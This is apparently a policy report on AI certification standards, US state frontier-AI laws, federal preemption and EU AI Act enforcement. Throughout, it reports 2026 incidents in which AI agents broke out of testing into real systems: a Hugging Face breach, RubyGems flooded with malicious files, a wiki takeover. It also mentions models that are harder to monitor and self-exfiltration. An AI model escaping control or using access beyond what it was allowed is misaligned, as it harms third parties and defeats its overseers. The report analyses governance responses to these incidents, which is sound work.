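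ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. The company must assess risks and effects on people, set requirements for deployment, audit itself and correct failures. An accredited certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate if the company fails to do so. But the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard does not require any particular agent to pass a common test. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, similarly writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard concerns the management system and not the agent's behaviour. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. The certifiers may have done their job properly, since the standard did not require them to check whether the models would stay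 inside a test environment.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must test it against thresholds the provider has defined in advance and judge the remaining risk acceptable, so a failed test could make a release unlawful. For most high-risk uses, though, the provider checks its own compliance. A general-purpose agent that isn't sold for a high-risk use usually falls outside these duties, although a separate EU code of practice covers the most capable models.

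The European standards are also late. The Commission requested them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, did not open for public comment until October 2025, and the standards bodies then aimed to finish the main texts by the end of 2026. Legislators postponed the duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready. The slow drafting gave people who wanted to delay the law a respectable reason.

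AIUC-1 tests the agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer that employs Trout, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the testers check whether an agent leaks data, uses tools unsafely or follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. An agent can fail, and customers that require the certificate would then not buy it. But AIUC helps companies fix gaps before testing begins, and some requirements covering the most serious risks are weak. For example, CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a control under which companies must "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse.

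Zeltser also worries about conflicts of interest, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on a bad certificate. This answer works for losses the policy would pay in full, but not for a catastrophe far above its limit. Outside bodies do part of the work. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British company's audits of operational controls, and Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports a partnership with the American accountants' institute. The partnership would reduce the conflict if the institute could decide who audits and what counts as a pass.

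AI standards rely heavily on documents partly because good tests are scarce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science and recommends legal protection for outsiders who evaluate models. This protection would produce evidence from people the developer had not chosen.

### Licensing private overseers

To avoid both slow committees and weak agencies, Ball (2025) proposes letting private overseers compete in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

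1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies with technical skill and independence from the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of them, which audits it every year against standards that the body has written and published.
3. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
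4. The overseer can withdraw the developer's protection. The commission can revoke a negligent overseer's licence, which removes the protection from all its clients.

The shield would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because Ball leaves developers liable for what their models do when the developers run them.

Ball drew on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In their version, government sets the outcomes it wants, and companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can switch between regulators. Ball's scheme is voluntary and postpones numerical targets until legislators have more data on harm.

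Private overseers have advantages in a field that changes every few months. They can pay enough to hire experts, revise standards without waiting for a legislature, and use AI to monitor developers continuously. A single overseer can work in several states, so companies don't face different rules in each. Ball would also have overseers examine the whole company instead of one model at a time, so they would see internal testing, where the 2026 break-ins happened. The scheme could also last, because overseers would earn fees from it and developers would want to keep their legal protection.

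However, developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient overseer. Ball's remedy is the threat that if one client causes a disaster, the overseer's other clients will lose their shields too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shield is worth $500 million to a developer and a lenient overseer would save it $50 million in testing and delay. The developer should choose a strict overseer only if the lenient one adds more than a 10% chance of losing the shield. If lenient oversight leads to a visible disaster 20% of the time and the commission always revokes the overseer's licence, the developer should choose the strict overseer. But if a new administration appoints commissioners who revoke only one licence in four, the chance of losing the shield falls to 5% and the lenient overseer becomes the better choice. Even conscientious commissioners might hesitate to revoke a licence, because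 doing so would punish clients that had done nothing wrong.

The voluntary scheme also depends on developers fearing lawsuits. Anton Leicht, in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, points out that careful developers would have little reason to join if liability law treated them predictably and fairly. People who want the scheme to succeed therefore have a reason to oppose sensible liability reforms. A federal statute barring tort claims against developers would make the shield worthless, disabling both liability and private oversight. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version could survive that statute, but legislators would need more political will to pass it.

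Leicht's concern about public expertise is probably the most serious in the long run. Officials who leave the work to private bodies may stop learning about the technology and eventually be unable to tell a good overseer from a bad one. They would also be poorly prepared to step in before a dangerous release, which private overseers have no legal power to stop.

### Boeing and Underwriters Laboratories

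The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees certify much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees authorised to do this work who replied reported undue pressure.

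Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying. After the second, China and the European Union grounded it before the FAA did.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), by contrast, has kept its authority for more than a century, whichever party held office. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical goods were likely to start fires. UL's engineers overload, overheat and burn products, so they can see a bad one fail. Inspectors then make unannounced visits to the factories. Insurers, retailers and local electrical inspectors came to reject many products without a recognised mark, and no president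 can reverse all those decisions. Companies have still deceived UL. In 1980 the owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the firm had used deceptive practices to get UL's approval for circuit breakers.

Payment alone does not explain why UL's system worked better than Boeing's, because manufacturers pay UL just as Boeing paid the employees who certified its aircraft. UL has thousands of customers, so losing one would do it little harm. Its engineers do not answer to a manufacturer's managers, and other laboratories can repeat its tests. The people who certified the MAX worked for the company whose schedule depended on their approval, and their safety assessment assumed that pilots would react to a fault within seconds. An electric kettle also stays much the same after its test, while Boeing changed MCAS during certification and AI developers often change models after release.

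Frontier AI resembles aviation in that a few developers know far more than their overseers and constantly update their products. Certification is more likely to work for AI agents that many businesses sell for narrow jobs such as payroll, where testers can define failure and customers can refuse to buy.

### Signs of a hollow standard

Anyone who has to decide how much a certificate is worth can check for several warning signs.

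- No agent could fail. If a policy, plan or log can satisfy every requirement, a company with a dangerous agent and well-organised files will pass.
- The certifier publishes no failures. A long list of certificates without a single refusal, suspension or withdrawal more likely means lenient auditors than excellent applicants.
- The company decides what the auditors examine. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so a vendor chooses which agent to certify, and with which tools and data.
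- The company chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire another after a bad report.

There is good evidence on how to fix the last of these. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Legislators who require audits, as Illinois has done for large frontier developers, could copy the random assignment and the central fund now. The repeat measurements will be harder to copy until two auditors can test the same agent and get the same answer.

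## State laws and the fight over federal preemption

Illinois was able to order audits of the country's largest AI developers without federal permission because states have a general power to pass laws for the health and safety of their residents. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. These include power over interstate commerce, which Congress could use to regulate AI, and a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it. But Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, so state AI laws have had little federal law to conflict with.

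A single state can also regulate developers based elsewhere. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each law applies to any developer whose models people in that state can use. A company could avoid a state's law only by giving up its customers there.

### Legal limits on the states

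Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. A preemption clause has to create rights or duties for private parties. A standalone ban on state AI laws would therefore be easier to challenge in court than a ban attached to federal rules for developers.

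Even without a federal statute, states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or excessively burden interstate trade. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause because judges inferred it from a clause that only gives power to Congress. It is an obvious basis for challenging state AI laws, since a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build another for one state.

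The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pigs were raised in other states. California treated its own farmers the same way, and the Court refused to strike down a law merely because it changed what businesses did elsewhere. The frontier laws also treat local and outside developers alike. A challenger would probably have to show that the burden on trade clearly outweighs the benefit, which is difficult when the main duty is to publish safety plans. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily.

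Free speech claims are a more serious threat to laws that rely on publication. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually let states make companies disclose plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. The court thought the state was forcing companies to give opinions on controversial questions. A developer could say the same about a duty to explain which risks it considers catastrophic. California would answer that test results and safety procedures are facts about a product. That is probably right for most of what its AI law requires, but less clearly right for the parts that call for judgement.

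### Why an executive order is not enough

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. A president's instructions to federal staff are neither, so a president can override state law only with a power granted by Congress or the Constitution. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is a close precedent. President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow an International Court of Justice ruling and reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind the state's courts.

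A president can still have federal lawyers challenge a state law, attach conditions to federal money where a statute allows it, and ask Congress to legislate. The threat of any of these may also persuade state legislators to back down.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The three laws that passed share a core template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Critics of SB 1047 had warned that a computing threshold could miss dangerous models trained more efficiently, and the three laws have the same weakness.

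California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

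Under California's law, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face breach did not. New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same wording, so a similar breach in 2027 might not be reportable there either. New York requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to Wiley Rein (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a new state office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, without another vote of the legislature.

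| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

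None of the three laws can stop a release. No official has to approve a model, and a developer may publish its report on the day of the launch. If a company's own framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of risk, releasing one would be a breach, but the company can change the framework. California requires only that it publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The state's attorney general might be able to use a breach to seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, but a judge would have to grant it.

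The penalties are also small. If a release is worth $100 million, a $1 million fine takes 1% of the gain, even if the company is certain to pay it. An amendment to New York's act cut its maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

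The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws probably restrain companies most when other people use what the companies publish. A plaintiff can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, and an insurer can ask why two developers treat the same risk differently.

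### The federal campaign and its results

In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gives his reasons, including the cost to start-ups of complying with different state laws and the effect of those laws beyond state borders.

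The first tool was litigation, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It joined a case against Colorado, but the case produced no ruling on whether the state's law was valid. By early December 2026 the task force had won no ruling against any of the three frontier laws, and SB 53 was still in force.

Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Government Technology reported that state legislators continued to advance AI bills despite that threat. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and signed its final version in March, and Illinois passed its own law that summer. The condition is also legally doubtful, because Congress did not make the money depend on a state's AI laws when it created the broadband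 programme in 2021.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to preempt state laws burdening AI development. Congress has not done so. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices displaces state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers. The commission responded with a proposed statement, but even a final version would only give its view of the law, which judges could reject. The statement would also have little bearing on the frontier laws, because they require companies to publish safety information and do not regulate what a model answers.

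### How Colorado's law failed

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Deployers would have had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's effects. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, which was due to take effect in February 2026.

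Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They could not agree on how, so in August 2025 they delayed the start to 30 June 2026. Trump's order then singled the law out, complaining that it might force AI models to produce false results. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side. In May, before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced the law with a weaker one that starts in 2027. The new law mostly requires companies to tell people when an automated system affects a decision about them, explain unfavourable results and offer human review. It drops the general duty of care and the requirements for risk programmes and assessments.

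Opponents only had to keep the law from taking effect until legislators preferred a compromise. They did not have to win a vote to leave AI discrimination unregulated or persuade a judge that the law was unconstitutional. The federal lawsuit may have hastened the compromise, but the delay and the governor's doubts preceded the lawsuit.

Much of the damage to Colorado's law came from the long wait before it was due to take effect. Companies could see the costs coming for two years before anyone benefited, the same weakness that opponents of the Affordable Care Act exploited. California's SB 53 took effect only three months after it was signed. Illinois's audit duty begins about 18 months after the governor signed it, which gives opponents nearly as long to fight it as Colorado's original timetable did.

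### The FRONTIER Act as a federal ceiling

The most detailed federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

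In some ways the bill is much stronger than the state laws. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. Ordinary breaches of the reporting rules could cost $1 million a day. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also lists loss of control as a reportable incident, even if no one is injured.

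In return, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The clause refers to "new" obligations, which might give states an argument for keeping laws they have already passed, but according to the summary it is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that deploy AI and set rules for state purchases. Most negligence claims would therefore probably survive. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for preemption.

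The bill does less well on durability. A new under secretary for AI security would write the rules and license the private bodies that assess the largest developers. The secretary of commerce would appoint this official, and the president can dismiss the secretary. The under secretary could exempt more companies by issuing a regulation that raises the thresholds for coverage, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. A private assessor would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours about an imminent catastrophe, but the secretary could decide to do nothing. No other federal official, including the president, could then restrict the model on the same grounds.

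State attorneys general could sue under the federal act if they opted in. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution. A US attorney general who wanted to protect a company might therefore sue it and settle on lenient terms.

A federal floor would keep the new federal powers but let states enforce stricter rules. Trahan produced a revision in November 2026, and Congress may see further versions in 2027. The first question in assessing them is whether the preemption clause bars states from regulating a subject at all, or only bars state rules that contradict the federal ones or are weaker than them.

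As an invented example, suppose federal rules prevent 40% of harmful releases in years when officials enforce them and none in other years. State rules alone would prevent 15% every year, but they add nothing when the federal rules are enforced. If officials enforce the federal rules half the time, a federal ceiling, which displaces state rules, prevents 20% of harmful releases on average. A federal floor prevents 27.5%, because state rules still apply in the years without federal enforcement. A ceiling prevents more than state rules alone only if officials enforce it more than 37.5% of the time.

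### Is one national rule better?

Supporters of a single federal rule have a good case. AI models cross state borders, and a large state can in effect set rules for people who have no vote there. Under a single rule, companies would deal with one office instead of several. Federal officials also have access to intelligence about foreign threats that a state emergency office lacks. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, defended the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

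For frontier safety, though, the patchwork is still mostly a prediction. The three laws are similar, and their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to send an incident report to three offices. The complaint is stronger for the many other state AI laws that cover smaller businesses, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those in place.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that preemption under the June draft could remove state laws before the federal government has the tests and qualified assessors to replace them. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. Federal officials would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and the largest developers would not need a licensed assessor until a year after the first licence. Its preemption clause has no delayed start,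 so the state duties would apparently end at once.

Another danger is that a court might strike down the federal duties but leave preemption in place. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, describes displacing state laws with a federal law that might not survive judicial review as a bold bet. The essay also calls it unfortunate that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* likewise recommends including them in the bill. Without them, an employee could report an incident to the government but would have no protection under the act against being fired for it.

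Congress could reduce these risks by letting preemption begin only once the federal rules are working, and end if officials stop enforcing them. A floor would be safer, but it may not pass. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption needs a compromise between the parties, and for many Republicans and companies, preemption is the reason to accept federal safety rules at all. A ceiling with real power to stop releases might be worth accepting if the alternative is three laws that cannot stop any, but not if Congress removed that power and kept the preemption.

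### Drafting a state law to last

State legislators can prepare for a hostile court and a hostile Congress. They can use a severability clause to instruct judges to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part, but the clause helps only if the rest can work alone. For example, a duty to follow a published framework means little if a court rules that the state cannot make companies publish one. A better draft would require the company to file the framework confidentially with the state if a court struck down the publication duty.

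More than one person should be able to enforce the law. In all three states, the main penalties depend on the attorney general. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits, while California lets employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Legislators who do not want to let every injured person sue could still let city or district attorneys, who answer to different voters, enforce the law.

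When states pass laws with matching text, it is harder to complain about a patchwork or argue that the laws burden trade. States can also adopt good ideas from each other. According to DLA Piper (2026), Illinois took whistleblower protection from California and larger penalties for repeat violations from New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar model in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But states can copy flaws too, as New York did with California's narrow definition of loss of control, and one court ruling on a shared definition could damage every state law that uses it. States would do better to use the same forms and thresholds but correct definitions that have failed.

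Finally, a law that ties duties to sales or use within the state has the same legal basis as California's pork rule. If legislators draft it carelessly, it will miss harm during testing, when the developer may have sold nothing. They can avoid that gap by requiring developers to disclose internal tests and incidents as a condition of offering any frontier model in the state. This condition might satisfy the dormant Commerce Clause, but the FRONTIER Act would still preempt it because the bill covers developers' duties wherever they arise. As a fallback, legislators could separately require every business that operates autonomous software, whether or not it develops AI, to report when that software breaks into someone else's computers. The bill's exception for generally applicable laws might protect that requirement.

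## Foreign law that reaches companies abroad

Congress can preempt the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not those of another country. A government usually can't enforce its laws abroad, but it can set the terms on which foreign companies sell to its residents. If a company then finds it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere, the foreign law also changes what the company does at home.

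The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the city where the European Union makes most of its rules. For example, after the EU required phones to use a common charging socket, Apple changed the iPhone's socket worldwide, although no American law required it.

### Do Bradford's conditions hold for frontier AI?

Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world only if it meets five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, targets of regulation that can't easily move elsewhere, and products that are costly to vary by region.

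The EU easily meets the first, with about 450 million fairly wealthy residents. A developer that earned a fifth of its $50 billion yearly revenue in Europe would lose $10 billion a year in sales by leaving.

Regulatory capacity means the skill to judge companies and the power to punish them. The EU has the power, but its unit for evaluating frontier models had 36 people, roughly one for each company the EU questioned in the first month of enforcement. National authorities, which enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, are also behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the European Commission that they had set up a required contact point, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026).

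European rules are stricter than American ones. They presume that a model is risky enough for the heaviest duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That threshold, which the European Commission is reviewing, is a tenth of the one in the three state laws. European rules also let officials remove a model from the market, which no state law does.

On the fourth condition, Bradford contrasts consumers with capital. A bank can move money offshore to escape a financial rule, but a developer can't move Europe's customers. Moving its headquarters wouldn't help either. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's powers apply wherever a company is based. But a developer can do its training, testing and internal work outside Europe, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

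The last condition is the most doubtful. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so if a developer tests a model more thoroughly or protects it better from theft to satisfy the EU, the same measures apply to the model it offers elsewhere. Access is much easier to split by region, since a developer can refuse European accounts. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU nearly four months after its American launch in 2023. In 2024 Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU, and Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones. The companies mainly blamed privacy and competition law, but they could respond to the AI Act the same way.

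Suppose a new model would add 10% to the revenue of the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, and European rules require three more months of testing. Delaying the release everywhere would cost $1.25 billion in sales, while delaying it only in Europe would cost $250 million. The developer would probably release the model in America first. European law is therefore more likely to change how developers test a model than to delay its release in America. Withholding a model from Europe also does not fully protect Europeans, because an agent running on American servers can still break into European computers.

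### Duties and the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under *Article 55*, their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, sale or use. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists duties to maintain adequate cybersecurity and, for developers outside Europe, to appoint an authorised representative there. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025).

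A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer sends a report on a model's risks to the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, before releasing the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the developer must also make named people responsible for those risks and for checking how the company manages them, and must give those people enough staff, money and computing power.

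Under the code, a developer should not release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge those criteria, but the developer does not need the office's approval to release a model.

Companies that don't sign the code must show that they comply in some other way. Officials can ask why their methods are weaker than the code's, so the code influences them too. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matched the code. This suggests that the company took enforcement seriously, but does not prove that it changed its practices.

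### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained four main powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It must state the legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model, or have outside experts test it | It needs staff or experts able to do so |
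| Request measures (Article 93) | Require a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently |

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can demand specific measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article does not set that condition for demanding that a model be withdrawn. A developer can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This may be quicker than a dispute, but it also lets a cautious Commission avoid one.

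*Article 101* allows fines for breaching the main duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. A $1 million state penalty is about ten minutes of revenue. A release worth $100 million would be unprofitable if the company thought it had more than about a 7% chance of paying the maximum European fine.

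Actual fines are likely to be much lower. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million, about 1.5% of the maximum under a competition law that allowed fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The same fraction of $1.5 billion is about $22 million, less than the release would earn. The EU's Court of Justice can also reduce or cancel a fine, so the threat of losing European sales probably restrains a large developer more than the fine does.

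### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

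Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 companies received requests, but most were not yet in informal contact with the office. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models.

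By mid-October the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked the companies how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected the EU, and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

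A developer that refused to answer could be fined, but none of these steps obliged a developer to delay or change a model. An open letter that Uuk describes urged European leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. It also asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, since the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has enough legal power but needs political backing, money and expertise.

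### Why an escape during testing may go unreported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but the law may not have required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) identifies two problems.

The first is the definition of a serious incident. The Act requires one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
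- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to property is the only part of the definition that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

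The Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines and the code of practice treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, and the code gives signatories five days to report one. The guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment, so they seem to cover attacks by models as well as attacks on them. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a developer could argue for a narrower reading.

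The second problem is whether the Act covers the model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. However, the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission told Soares that duties to assess and reduce risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is built around products on the market.

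In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI released one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting the incident.

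OpenAI did not report an earlier incident. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. RubyGems closed to new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI says the agents were using the site for harmless tasks. Independent researchers made the episode public in September, and the Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly. It also says that OpenAI never reported its agents' takeover of the German-language wiki, but Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report on it. Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how,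 when and what to report.

Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the AI Office clarify its guidelines and treat developers that report every incident more leniently. It could do both without new legislation, but a later Commission could withdraw the changes just as easily. Bastians and Herbosch would also like the duty to cover models that a company uses only internally if those models have substantial effects in the EU, though they are unsure that the current Act allows this. Amending the Act would fix both problems more durably, but legislators would have to reopen a law that many companies want to weaken.

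### Europe's own change of direction

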